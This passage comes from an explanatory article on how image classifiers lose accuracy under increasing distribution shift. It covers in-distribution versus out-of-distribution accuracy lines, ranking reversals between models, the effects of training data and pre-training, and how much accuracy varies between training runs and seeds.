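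This is a fairly weak safeguard. If the errors in the two measurements were independent, two equally accurate models would differ by more than 1.5 points about 16% of the time. The actual rate is probably lower, because the models classify the same images and tend to misclassify the same ones. The rule can also give inconsistent ties. If three models scored 85.0%, 86.2% and 87.4%, the middle one would tie with both of the others, but the first and last would not tie with each other.

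Some of the changes in order are larger than these intervals. The developers also found changes in order when they applied seven levels of ImageNet-C's contrast corruption. That corruption is a formula with no random element, so flaws in generated images can't be the only cause.

### When accuracies fall on a line

Large comparisons of models are more reassuring. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. They plotted each model's ID accuracy against its OOD accuracy on several sets of unaltered photographs and video frames, using a scale on both axes that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. They fitted a straight line to the 78 models trained on ImageNet without a special robustness method.

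The line fit the data closely. Its r², the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that it accounts for, was 1.00 for ImageNetV2 (the repeat of ImageNet's test set), 0.95 for ObjectNet (oddly posed objects), and 0.95 and 0.83 for two sets of video frames. A model with higher ID accuracy therefore nearly always had higher OOD accuracy too.

Taori and colleagues use the line as a baseline for robustness. A model that falls from 90% to 76% is still more accurate under shift than one that falls from 80% to 75%, but it started with an advantage. They define effective robustness as

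ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f)),

where β gives the OOD accuracy that the line predicts from ID accuracy. A model on the line has ρ = 0. On ImageNetV2, even the notable exceptions among highly accurate models, which had far more training data, were only about 1 to 2 points above the line.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to more than 3,000 trained models and other kinds of shift. For models trained on CIFAR-10, r² was 0.990 under fog and 0.940 under brightness changes. For satellite images from later years, it was 0.984. CIFAR-10 models moved along the same line during training and when the researchers changed the hyperparameters or the amount of training data.

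They offer a simple theory of why this happens. Suppose two classes have bell-shaped distributions centred at μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ labels an image x by the sign of θ · x. Its ID accuracy is Φ(r), where

r = θ · μ / (σ‖θ‖)

and Φ(r) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below r. Now let the shift multiply μ by α and σ by γ, and move the centres by an amount β in a random direction Δ (a different β from the baseline above). OOD accuracy becomes

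Φ( (α/γ) · r + β θ · Δ / (γσ‖θ‖) ).

The last term is tiny for images, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to θ. Applying the inverse of Φ to both accuracies therefore gives a straight line with slope α/γ. With a slope of 0.7, for example, ID accuracies of 80%, 90% and 99% correspond to OOD accuracies of about 72%, 82% and 95%.

Under the theory, if every degree of shift changed only α and γ, each degree would have its own line, but all the lines would slope upwards. Models would then be in the same order at every degree, so the better of two models at D4 would also be the better one at D5.

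### Shifts that break the line

Gaussian noise, the shift in NoisyMNIST, is one of the clearest exceptions. When Miller and colleagues added it to CIFAR-10 images, r² was only 0.44. Their theory suggests this happens because real images vary much more in some directions than in others, while the noise adds the same amount of variation in every direction. The noise therefore does more damage to classifiers that rely on features that vary little in the original images.

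A small example shows how this can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a feature has mean m in one class and −m in the other, with standard deviation σ. A classifier that uses only this feature has accuracy Φ(m/√(σ² + s²)) after noise of standard deviation s is added. Let the "local" feature have m = 0.5 and σ = 0.2, and the "global" feature have m = 1 and σ = 0.5.

| Standard deviation of added noise | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
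|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with local feature (%) | 99.4 | 96.1 | 86.8 | 72.8 |
| Accuracy with global feature (%) | 97.7 | 96.8 | 94.1 | 85.5 |

The local feature is better on clean images because it varies so little within each class, but that also makes it very sensitive to noise. The global feature becomes better at a noise level of about 0.17. Li and colleagues' explanation predicts this kind of reversal. If the noise in each feature were proportional to that feature's own σ, both ratios would shrink by the same factor and the order would never change. In a similar check on CIFAR-10, Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the images, and r² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

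Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues found the same contrast between shifts in *Models Out Of Line*, which compares three families of methods for pruning CIFAR-10 networks (removing many of their weights). Under brightness changes, r² averaged between 0.89 and 0.97. Under Gaussian noise, it averaged between 0.10 and 0.47, and in one family, networks that were more accurate on clean images tended to be less accurate on noisy ones.

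The linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy can also fail under natural shifts. Camelyon17 contains tissue images that may show breast cancer, and its OOD images come from a hospital not represented in training. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ID accuracy ranged from about 50% (chance level) to 95% in OOD accuracy. The variation remained large after they averaged each model's results over ten training runs.

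In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues looked for a linear relationship between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy in 172 pairs of datasets, using more than 31,000 networks. OOD accuracy clearly rose with ID accuracy in only some pairs. In others, models with nearly the same ID accuracy had very different OOD accuracies, all models did badly on the OOD images, or there was no clear pattern. They never saw OOD accuracy fall systematically as ID accuracy rose, and they still recommend choosing models with high ID accuracy.

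Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, did find such falls. They took ten networks already trained on Camelyon17 and retrained the last layer of each with ten seeds for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. Among classifiers built on the same network, OOD accuracy usually fell as ID accuracy rose, though the differences in ID accuracy were small. The pattern was clearer when they used a training method that pushes models to rely on different features. They also found falling trends, to varying extents, in four of five other datasets.

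The choice of models to plot can hide these trends. When Teney and colleagues kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the falling trends disappeared. The points formed a nearly vertical band, like one of the patterns Wenzel and colleagues describe. So a broad comparison that shows no falling trends is weak evidence that none exist among closely related models.

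*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task, can also make OOD accuracy fall as ID accuracy rises. For linear classifiers, the paper proves that OOD error must be large under certain conditions on the noise and these features.

In 2025, *CNS-Bench* re-examined the line relating ID to OOD accuracy at each scale of its generated shifts, using 16 models trained on ImageNet. The relation was statistically significant for most shifts and scales, but its strength varied. For graffiti style, the line was steeper at the strongest scale than with no shift, so a given lead in ID accuracy went with a larger lead in OOD accuracy. A statistically significant trend is one that would be unlikely to arise by chance, but individual models can still lie far from it.

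### Reversals among close models

A strong overall trend is compatible with frequent reversals between similar models. Suppose the OOD accuracies of many models have a standard deviation of 10 points, and a line from ID accuracy fits them with r² = 0.95. The models then typically lie about 2.2 points above or below the line (10 × √0.05). If these deviations are independent and bell-shaped, the chance that two models appear in the opposite order to the one the line predicts depends on how far apart the predictions are:

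| Predicted difference in OOD accuracy | Chance of the opposite order |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 38% |
| 3 points | 17% |
| 5 points | 6% |
| 10 points | less than 0.1% |

Two models chosen at random from such a collection would show a reversal about 7% of the time, or about 27% if r² were 0.44, as it is for Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10. An r² calculated over everything from old, weak networks to the latest ones therefore helps little in choosing between two of the best.

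The results for Li and colleagues' nine methods fit this picture, although the comparison is between noisy test sets, not between clean and noisy images. Five pairs of methods changed order between D4 and D5, and all five were within 7 points at D4. None of the 44 pairs that were further apart changed order at D5, but one had done so by D6. With ResNet-50, IB-IRM led CAD by 12 points at D4 but trailed it by only 0.4 points at D6.

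For noise like this, a large lead at a mild degree is reasonable evidence of a lead at the next degree, but a small lead is not. A developer who used the small network and chose CAD over Mixup for its 0.9-point lead at D4 would have been more than 10 points behind Mixup at D6.

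## How training data and pre-training change the curve

A developer can try to move the point at which accuracy falls by changing the images a model learns from. The most direct change is to add shifted images to the training set. Li and colleagues tried this with the ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet, again fitting only its final layer and leaving the other weights frozen (a procedure called linear probing). They fitted that layer to D0 alone, then to D0 and D1, and so on up to D4. The table gives the largest degree up to which accuracy stayed at 80% or more:

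| Final layer fitted to | NoisyMNIST | RotatedMNIST | NoisyImageNet15 | LR-ImageNet15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D0 | D0 | D4 | D2 | D4 |
| D0 and D1 | D2 | D4 | D2 | D5 |
| D0 to D2 | D3 | D5 | D3 | D6 |
| D0 to D3 | D4 | D6 | D3 | D6 |
| D0 to D4 | D4 | D7 | D3 | D6 |

On noisy digits, adding D1 to the training set raised accuracy at D1 from 39.8% to 97.3%. It also raised accuracy at D2, still unseen in training, from 24.8% to 90.2%. A fixed set of images is divided among the training degrees, so these gains did not come from extra images. Accuracy on clean digits fell only slightly, from 98.4% for the classifier trained on clean digits alone to 96.6% for the one trained on D0 to D4.

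The gains soon stopped on noisy birds. Even the classifier fitted to D0 to D4 scored only 76.6% at D4. A vision transformer (ViT) fitted only to clean birds scored 89.3% there, so the photographs can still be classified at that degree. The limit is therefore in the ResNet-50's frozen features, which a new final layer can only recombine.

### Training on clean and strongly shifted images

These training sets included every degree up to the strongest one. Training on strongly shifted images might protect against milder shifts even without the degrees in between, so developers would not have to collect images at every degree. Li and colleagues tested this by training networks from scratch on D0 and one shifted degree, using ordinary training (ERM). They averaged the results over 20 models and compared them with models trained only on clean images.

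Models trained on clean and very noisy digits were also more accurate under milder noise, but models trained on upright and strongly rotated digits did not get the same benefit at the angles in between. At the mildest rotations, they could be less accurate than models trained only on upright digits. Results were similar for the small convolutional network and the ResNet-50. Domain generalisation methods gave limited help on rotated digits.

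Li and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the task. A likely reason for the difference is that noise leaves each part of the digit in place, while rotation moves it. To read a very noisy digit, a classifier has to combine weak evidence from many pixels. Suppose each of n pixels has mean 0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other, with independent noise of standard deviation s. Adding up the pixels gives an accuracy of

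Φ(0.1 · √n / s),

where Φ is again the normal probability function. At s = 0.8, a single pixel gives 55% accuracy and 400 pixels give 99.4%. The same sum over 400 pixels works even better at s = 0.4, where accuracy is practically 100%. A rule that copes with strong noise therefore copes with weak noise too.

Rotation has no such guarantee. A stroke turned by 80 degrees falls on different pixels from the upright stroke, and one turned by 40 degrees may overlap little with either. A network can learn separate patterns for the two training angles and recognise nothing in between. The extra angle can also make some strokes ambiguous, because the top bar of a 7 turned by 80 degrees is nearly vertical, like an upright 1. This could explain the harm at mild rotations, though nobody has tested it on these models.

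Part of the harm may simply come from halving the number of upright digits in the mixed models' training set, since with two training degrees each gets 30,000 of the 60,000 MNIST training images. Keeping the number of upright digits the same in both training sets would show how much this matters.

### Augmentation and coverage

Augmentation adds variety to training data without requiring new photographs. Friedman and Chowers trained classifiers with and without RandAugment, a common augmentation method, and tested them on their generated images. On the extend shift, in which the test images come from a growing part of the generator's latent space, augmentation raised every model's accuracy on unshifted images and flattened its accuracy curve. Accuracy still dropped by around 10% between the training distribution and the shifted images. Friedman and Chowers suggest that augmentation helps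 by widening the range of images seen in training, which makes the test images more familiar.

They then tested the number of training images separately from the range those images cover. They used ResNet20, a small convolutional network, and the overlap shift, in which the test half of the latent space tilts away from the training half. The standard training set has 50,000 images, as many as CIFAR-10's. Doubling it with images from the same half barely changed the drop in accuracy. When they drew training images from the whole latent space instead, the drop disappeared.

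The last result tests the explanation more than it offers a remedy. A training set drawn from the whole space is not biased toward any direction, so a tilted test half is as similar to the training data as an untilted one. The flat curve shows that the tilted images are not inherently harder, but not that a network can learn to handle images outside its training range. The comparison covers only one network and one of the three shifts.

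Djolonga and colleagues found that networks pre-trained on more images had more even accuracy across changes in an object's angle, location and size. They pre-trained networks on between 1 million and 13 million photographs from ImageNet-21k, a larger collection than ordinary ImageNet with many more than the usual 1,000 classes. They then trained each network further on ordinary ImageNet and tested it on SI-Score, a set of images of objects pasted onto backgrounds. For each network, they divided the accuracy at each angle by the accuracy at its best angle, and made similar comparisons for location and size. Among object sizes, accuracy improved most for small objects, which covered 10% to 20% of the image.

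The gains extended to other shifted test sets. For ResNet-101x3, which is deeper and three times wider than ResNet-50, moving from 1 million images and 112,000 training steps to 13 million images and 1.12 million steps typically cut the error rate by 20% to 30%. That would lower a 40% error rate to between 28% and 32%. Using ResNet-101x3 instead of ResNet-50 cut errors by a further 5% to 20%. With fewer than 13 million images, training for 1.12 million steps gave lower accuracy than training for 457,000.

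The two studies differ in what extra images can add. In the overlap shift, the training rule excludes part of the latent space, so doubling the sample adds nothing from that part. Ordinary photographs already show objects at many sizes, places and angles, though some combinations are rare. If one photograph in 100,000 shows an upside-down chair, 1 million photographs contain about 10 and 13 million contain about 130.

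The experiments also differ in scale. Going from 50,000 images to 100,000 is a much smaller change than going from 1 million to 13 million, and ResNet20 is far smaller than either network Djolonga and colleagues used. The results are compatible if extra images help mainly by filling gaps in coverage. In that case, 1,000 photographs from a missing lighting condition might help a developer more than 100,000 from conditions the training set already covers.

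### CLIP and ImageNet pre-training

Pre-training on a large collection could provide that coverage in advance. Li and colleagues compared networks pre-trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs with CLIP networks, which learned from captioned images. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes fitted to clean images only:

| Accuracy (%) | Digits, D0 | Digits, D1 | Digits, D4 | Birds, D0 | Birds, D1 | Birds, D4 | Birds, D10 |
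|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 98.4 | 39.8 | 12.4 | 97.7 | 92.7 | 61.7 | 17.2 |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | 98.1 | 55.4 | 21.1 | 93.8 | 87.7 | 46.5 | 12.4 |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet | 98.4 | 69.7 | 25.6 | 98.3 | 92.9 | 89.3 | 61.5 |
| ViT-B/32, CLIP | 98.8 | 89.7 | 31.2 | 94.4 | 92.1 | 72.7 | 27.6 |

With both network designs, CLIP pre-training does better than ImageNet pre-training on noisy digits but worse on noisy birds. The bird comparison favours ImageNet pre-training because it already included all 15 kinds of bird as classes.

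The ImageNet networks have another advantage at D0. For the degrees used in fitting, Li and colleagues say they measured accuracy on photographs from ImageNet's training set that were held out from fitting the new final layer. The ImageNet networks had already seen those photographs, with their labels, in pre-training. The other degrees use validation photographs, which were new to the networks. The published figures are consistent with this account. When D1 joins the fitting set, the ImageNet ViT's accuracy at D1 rises from 92.9% to 98.4%, while CLIP's rises only from 92.1% to 93.7%.

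The ImageNet ViT's drop from 98.3% to 61.5% therefore probably includes several points not caused by noise. Measuring the drop from D1 avoids this problem. The two ViTs are less than 1 point apart at D1, but the ImageNet version leads by 34 points at D10. Familiarity with the classes seems to matter more as the noise grows.

On the low-resolution birds, however, the ImageNet ResNet-50's lead over CLIP shrinks from 4.4 points at D0 to 0.2 at D5 and D6, then grows to 6.6 at D8.

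### Why light noise hurts CLIP on digits

Networks trained from scratch on clean digits were much more accurate under light noise than pre-trained networks. With ResNet-50, the gap between CLIP and the network trained from scratch grew by more than 40 percentage points from D0 to D1, which puts the accuracy of the network trained from scratch at about 95% or higher. On rotated digits, the pre-trained networks were slightly worse under mild and moderate rotation but much better under strong rotation.

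Li and colleagues suggest that Gaussian noise is very rare in the images used to train CLIP, whereas rotation is more common. The bird results show that this can't be the whole explanation. The same noise setting lowers the CLIP ResNet-50's accuracy by 43 points on digits at D1 but by only 6 on birds. On ImageNet photographs, *SwordBench* found that Gaussian noise visibly lowered CLIP's accuracy only from severity level 3. *LAION-C* also showed that noisy images are easy to find on the web. Noisy white digits on a plain black background may be rare in the training images even if noise in general is not.

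The comparison with networks trained from scratch also doesn't isolate the effect of pre-training. Training from scratch adjusted every layer to digits, while the pre-trained layers stayed frozen. Some of the apparent harm from pre-training may therefore come from linear probing, the only adaptation method Li and colleagues tried. The ViT trained from scratch also had augmented digits to learn from.

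The frozen features contained enough information to read lightly noisy digits. Fitting the layer to both D0 and D1 raised the CLIP ResNet-50's accuracy at D1 from 55.4% to 95.9%. The layer fitted only to clean digits had evidently relied on features that noise disturbs. On birds, adding D1 to the fitting set sometimes reduced accuracy. It raised the CLIP ResNet-50's accuracy at D1 from 87.7% to 90.5% but lowered it at D7 from 19.9% to 15.7%.

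Adjusting more of the network may work better. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how far common alterations move an image's embedding, the list of numbers a network produces to describe it. They used the radius of the smallest ball that contains the embeddings of all altered versions of one image, which is 0 if the alterations don't change the embedding. Average accuracy was roughly linear in this kind of measure. Further training that reduced the movement while keeping the embeddings useful made the networks more robust.

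Liu and colleagues also found that CLIP's vision transformers were more stable than its ResNets of similar size under all nine alterations tested. In the digit test, the CLIP ViT likewise kept 89.7% accuracy at D1, while the ResNet-50 kept 55.4%. When Friedman and Chowers trained networks on their small generated dataset, however, ResNet20 lost less accuracy than a vision transformer. They attribute this to ResNet20's stronger built-in assumptions about images. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere in the image, while a transformer has to learn more of this regularity from data. Which design is more stable may therefore depend on the amount of training data.

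Pre-training on large collections of captioned images doesn't guarantee a flat curve. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared CLIP, SigLIP and ALIGN, all trained on images and text, without adapting any of them. On a person-recognition task, ALIGN had the highest accuracy on clean images but fell almost to chance under very light noise. CLIP and SigLIP lost much less accuracy.

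### Learning without labels

*CNS-Bench* gives a cleaner comparison of pre-training methods because it uses one network design, ViT-B/16, throughout. Some of its networks learned first from ImageNet's images without labels (self-supervised pre-training) and then from the labels. MAE learns to fill in hidden parts of an image, while MoCo v3 and DINO learn to give similar features to different views of the same image. The scores are mean relative corruption errors over the benchmark's 14 generated shifts:

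| Pre-training | Mean relative CE (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| ImageNet with labels | 0.926 |
| ImageNet-21k with labels | 0.722 |
| MAE, ImageNet without labels | 0.732 |
| MoCo v3, ImageNet without labels | 0.669 |
| DINO, ImageNet without labels | 0.636 |

Labelled training on the larger ImageNet-21k reduces the accuracy loss, perhaps because it makes the shifted images more familiar. The self-supervised methods MoCo v3 and DINO reduce it further with about a tenth as many images. *CNS-Bench* concludes that self-supervised pre-training improves robustness more than additional labelled data does.

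The conclusion depends on the choice of supervised baseline. DeiT3-B, a transformer of similar size with a more modern training recipe, trained only on labelled ImageNet images and scored 0.610, better than all three self-supervised networks. Some of the self-supervised networks' advantage over the 0.926 baseline may therefore be due to the baseline's older recipe.

Larger models also tend to be more robust, though not at every step up in size. From the smallest DeiT3 model to the largest, the scores are 0.747, 0.758, 0.610, 0.574 and 0.582, where lower is better. The larger models are generally more accurate on unshifted images too, so their gain in robustness is not separate from their gain in accuracy.

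### Models of 2025 and 2026

The networks in Li and colleagues' comparison date from 2021 or earlier. *DINOv3* (2025) reports results for a newer model of the same name, a large self-supervised model from Meta, using linear probes fitted to ImageNet. The model had the best ImageNet-C result of those compared, including SigLIP 2 and PE, two strong models trained on images and text. Its accuracy on ObjectNet, which shows objects in odd poses, was 13 points higher than its predecessor DINOv2's. Linear probing can therefore give strong results when the frozen features are good, at least on a task close to ordinary photographs. The ImageNet-C result is an average, so it doesn't show where accuracy begins to fall.

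*DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) adapted DINOv3 with LoRA, the compact weight changes described earlier, for a different task, marking the altered parts of a photograph, and tested it at increasing noise levels. One version's F1 score, which reflects both missed areas and false alarms, fell only from 0.907 to 0.892 at the strongest noise. The result is encouraging, but it might not apply to classifying objects.

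Results at a fixed severity are also available for video models. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) tested five of them on recognising actions in cooking videos with six kinds of corruption:

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy at severity 5 (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 79.2 | 62.9 | 16.3 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 74.7 | 56.6 | 18.1 |
| V-JEPA 1 | 64.3 | 48.9 | 15.4 |
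| VideoMAEv2 | 54.0 | 37.0 | 17.0 |
| VideoPrism | 34.1 | 14.9 | 19.2 |

Newer pre-training raised accuracy overall more than it reduced the drop under shift. V-JEPA 2.1, which learns by predicting the features of hidden parts of a video, was the most accurate at every severity. But all five models lost between 15 and 19 points, so most of its lead at severity 5 was already there on clean videos.

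Models that answer questions about images don't always lose more accuracy as a corruption becomes more severe. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tested them at low, middle and high severity on MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions with images. InternVL3.5-8B lost 4.6, 11.7 and 12.3 points as zoom blur increased. But Gemma3-12B lost 8.9 points under glass blur at low severity and only 4.6 at middle severity, and two InternVL3.5 models also lost slightly less at the middle level than at the low one. These questions test reasoning as well as recognition, so the scores don't translate directly into image classification accuracy, but they show that testing only at middle severity can miss a larger loss at low severity from the same corruption.

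## How much accuracy varies between training runs

A difference of a few percentage points in accuracy between two models may come from their training methods or from chance. Chance differences arise because the test images are a limited sample and because the random seed changes the trained model. Hyperparameters also change the model, but the experimenter chooses them. More test images reduce sampling error, and more training runs average out the effect of the seed, but neither makes a comparison fair if one method's hyperparameters were better suited to it than the other's were.

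### The sample of test images

Let a be the accuracy that a trained model would have on an unlimited supply of test images at one degree of shift. Its measured accuracy on n randomly chosen images varies around a with a standard deviation of

√(a(1 − a)/n).

At 50% accuracy, the sampling error is 0.5 percentage points for each NoisyMNIST test set, which has 10,000 images, and 1.8 points for each set of noisy birds, which has 750. At 98% accuracy, it is only 0.14 and 0.5 points, respectively. The middle of an accuracy curve is therefore less certain than the top, even for a single model.

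When all degrees reuse the same original images, as in Li and colleagues' test sets, the sampling errors at different degrees are correlated. If the 750 photographs happen to be easier than most, measured accuracy will probably be too high at many degrees. This correlation helps in measuring drops between degrees, but it makes an average over the whole curve less precise than it would be if the errors were independent. With a sampling error of 1.8 points at each of ten degrees, the average would have an error of 0.6 points if the ten errors were independent, but 1.8 points if they were perfectly correlated.

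### Repeated runs on the same images

The sampling formula describes how much one model's accuracy varies across new samples of images. Accuracy can vary by a different amount between training runs, which produce new models tested on the same images. Suppose the average accuracy on the 750 birds is 50%. If every run gets the same 375 photographs right, all the scores are identical, although a new sample of birds could move them all by 1.8 points. If each run has an independent 50% chance of getting each photograph right, the scores have a spread of 1.8 points, although no run is really better than another.

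Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, turned this distinction into an estimate of how much runs really differ. Let eᵢ be the share of runs that misclassify image i. If a run's error on one image doesn't affect its chance of an error on another, the scores have a variance (squared spread) of

(1/n²) · Σ eᵢ(1 − eᵢ).

Images that every run gets right, or every run gets wrong, add nothing to this sum. Any variance beyond it suggests that some runs would also be more accurate on an unlimited supply of images. The estimate of the true variance is

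n/(n − 1) · [observed variance − (1/n²) · Σ eᵢ(1 − eᵢ)].

Jordan trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the seed. Accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.149 points, of which independent errors on the test images would alone produce 0.145. That leaves a true standard deviation of about 0.033 points between runs, so the runs were almost equally good. The sampling formula gives 0.23 points at this accuracy, which overestimates the spread between runs.

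The formula is still useful as an upper limit, because independent errors can't produce a larger spread than √(a(1 − a)/n). At D4 of the noisy birds, Li and colleagues' ResNet-50 with ImageNet pre-training scored 61.7% ± 1.3 over three runs. The limit there is 1.8 points, so the three classifiers may be equally good. On 10,000 digits the limit is at most 0.5 points, so a spread of several points is strong evidence of real differences between classifiers.

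### Seeds and hyperparameters

Even without a shift, the difference in accuracy between two seeds can be large enough to mistake for an improvement in method. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds. The standard deviation was 0.23 points, but accuracy ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. With 50 seeds on ImageNet, starting from pre-trained networks, the standard deviation was about 0.1 points and the range about 0.4 to 0.5 points. Jordan's analysis suggests that much of this variation could come from independent errors on a limited test set.

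The seed usually determines the initial weights, the data order and any random alterations to the training images. In Jordan's longer CIFAR-10 runs, varying only the initial weights gave a spread of 0.158 points, compared with 0.160 when all three varied. Multiplying a single initial weight by 1.001 changed the final predictions almost as much as a new seed did. So fixing the data order, for example, doesn't make long training runs much more repeatable.

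Hyperparameters can affect the spread in accuracy between runs as well as the average. When Jordan doubled the learning rate from its best value of 0.5, the observed spread rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated true variance rose fivefold. Shorter training had a larger effect. After 4 passes through the training data, the true spread was 0.52 points, about 16 times as large as after 64 passes.

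If training runs differ in both seed and hyperparameters, the spread in their accuracy reflects both. Suppose half the runs use a learning rate that gives 80% accuracy on average, and the other half use one that gives 70%. If the seed causes a standard deviation of 3 points at each learning rate, the overall standard deviation is √(5² + 3²), or about 5.8 points. A wider search over learning rates would increase it, so the result depends on the search as well as the training method. To isolate the seed's effect, an experimenter has to fix the hyperparameters and repeat the training with different seeds.

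Li and colleagues varied both the seed and the hyperparameters when they compared training methods on noisy digits. But for ordinary training (ERM), they fixed the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and dropout, and ERM has no extra penalty to tune, so those runs probably differ in little besides the seed. The three ResNet-50 models that did best at D4 had an accuracy spread of 0.3 points at D4, 5.5 at D5 and 14.6 at D6. Choosing the models by their D4 scores helps keep the spread at D4 small, but it doesn't explain the much larger spread at D6.

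### Steep curves and large spreads

Small differences in how much shift each model tolerates become large differences in accuracy where the curve is steep. Suppose all runs have the same accuracy curve A(d), except that each run's curve lies a small distance t to the right or left. A run's accuracy at degree d is then

A(d − t) ≈ A(d) − t · A′(d).

Since A(d) is the same for every run, the spread of accuracy is about

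|A′(d)| × (spread of t).

If t has a spread of 0.1 degrees, accuracy has a spread of 2 points where the curve falls by 20 points per degree, and 0.1 points where it falls by 1 point per degree. The spread in accuracy should therefore be small at the top of the curve, large on the steep part, and small again near chance.

One of Li and colleagues' linear probes provides a test. It uses CLIP's vision transformer (ViT-B/32) with the final layer fitted to D0 and D1 of NoisyMNIST. The ± figures are most likely standard deviations over the three seeds. The slope at each degree is half the difference between the accuracies at the degrees on either side. The last column gives the spread of t that would produce the ± figure.

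| Degree | Mean accuracy (%) | ± (points) | Slope (points lost per degree) | Implied spread of t (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D0 | 98.5 | 0.2 | – | – |
| D1 | 97.8 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 0.06 |
| D2 | 91.5 | 1.0 | 14.3 | 0.07 |
| D3 | 69.3 | 4.2 | 23.3 | 0.18 |
| D4 | 45.0 | 5.6 | 19.7 | 0.28 |
| D5 | 29.9 | 5.5 | 11.5 | 0.48 |
| D6 | 22.1 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 0.68 |
| D7 | 17.8 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 0.93 |
| D8 | 15.4 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.11 |
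| D9 | 14.2 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.52 |
| D10 | 12.9 | 1.3 | – | – |

The spread rises and falls as predicted, from 0.2 points on clean digits to 5.6 at D4 and back to 1.3 at D10. But it peaks at D4 and is almost as large at D5, while the curve is steepest at D3. If each curve had moved sideways by one constant amount, the number in the last column would stay about the same throughout, but it grows about 27-fold.

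Having only three runs doesn't explain this mismatch. Three runs could easily give a spread of t that is too high or too low, but every row uses the same three runs, so the error would be the same in each. The approximation does become rough at the bottom of the table, where t is no longer small.

A better fit comes from assuming that each run tolerates a certain percentage more or less noise, so that the displacement grows in proportion to the degree. The percentage needed to explain the spread still varies fivefold, from about 3.5% at D2 to 17% at D9, so something else must separate the runs under strong noise. For example, classifiers that can no longer recognize the digits may default to different answers.

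Some of the other probes fit the simple model better. When the ResNet-50 with ImageNet pre-training is fitted to clean birds, its accuracy on low-resolution birds falls fastest at D9, where the spread is also largest (4.6 points). The implied spread of t is fairly steady from D6 to D9, at 0.3 to 0.4 degrees. But the results for the same network fitted to upright digits contradict the model. Its accuracy on rotated digits falls fastest at D5, by about 13 points per degree, yet the three runs there agree to within rounding (± 0.0). The largest spread, 1.2 points, is at D10, where the curve is much flatter. A steep curve produces a large spread in accuracy only if the runs' curves are shifted sideways from each other.

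The seed also affects these probes less directly than it affects the training of a whole network. The fitted layer is a logistic regression, which has a single best solution for given training images and a given penalty on large weights. Jordan found a spread below 0.01 points when repeatedly training a similar linear model on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues' three runs therefore probably differ in the digits and noise used for fitting, or in the strength of the penalty, which they chose by search.

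### Equally good on clean images

Training on clean images may not determine how a model behaves on shifted ones. D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out images from the training distribution. Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* explains that these models can behave differently in use, even between runs of the same training procedure, and that this can happen after developers have dealt with familiar problems such as badly curated data.

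Suppose two features of a clean digit predict its label equally well, but only one stays reliable under noise. If half the training runs rely on each feature, all the runs might score 98% on clean digits, while on noisy digits half score 90% and half score 60%. The standard deviation across runs would be 0 points on clean digits and 15 points on noisy ones. Testing on more clean digits wouldn't show which feature each run relies on.

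Jordan measured this kind of difference by training 1,000 ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet with identical hyperparameters. After removing the part that independent errors explain, the estimated spreads were:

| Test set | Estimated true spread (points) |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 0.034 |
| ImageNetV2 (repeat of ImageNet's test set) | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet (oddly posed objects) | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R (drawings and other renditions) | 0.181 |
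| ImageNet-Sketch (sketches) | 0.257 |

The spread in accuracy between runs is more than seven times as large on sketches as on the validation set. It is still small in absolute terms, although Jordan estimates that 50 runs would on average include two that differ by more than 1 point on sketches. These test sets don't apply one type of shift at increasing strengths, so they can't show whether the spread keeps growing as the shift gets stronger.

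The differences in accuracy between runs were largely specific to the kind of shift. Across the 1,000 networks, the r² between accuracy on ImageNet-R and accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, which both contain many sketch-like images, was 0.14. For every other pair of test sets, r² was below 0.01.

Jordan says the cause of the extra spread is unknown but notes that the results agree with a theory that Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Madry proposed in 2024. They analysed logistic regression without pre-training and found that a model's starting weights matter more for images outside the support of the training distribution. For example, if a corner pixel is black (value 0) in every training image, the weight attached to it keeps its random starting value. That weight has no effect while the pixel is black, but when noise turns the pixel grey, it raises or lowers a class's score.

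### Two clusters among five seeds

The seed can affect accuracy far more than it did for Jordan's networks. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) trained networks to judge whether two objects in an image are identical. They chose the hyperparameters by in-distribution accuracy, then trained each network with five seeds and tested it on three unfamiliar kinds of object.

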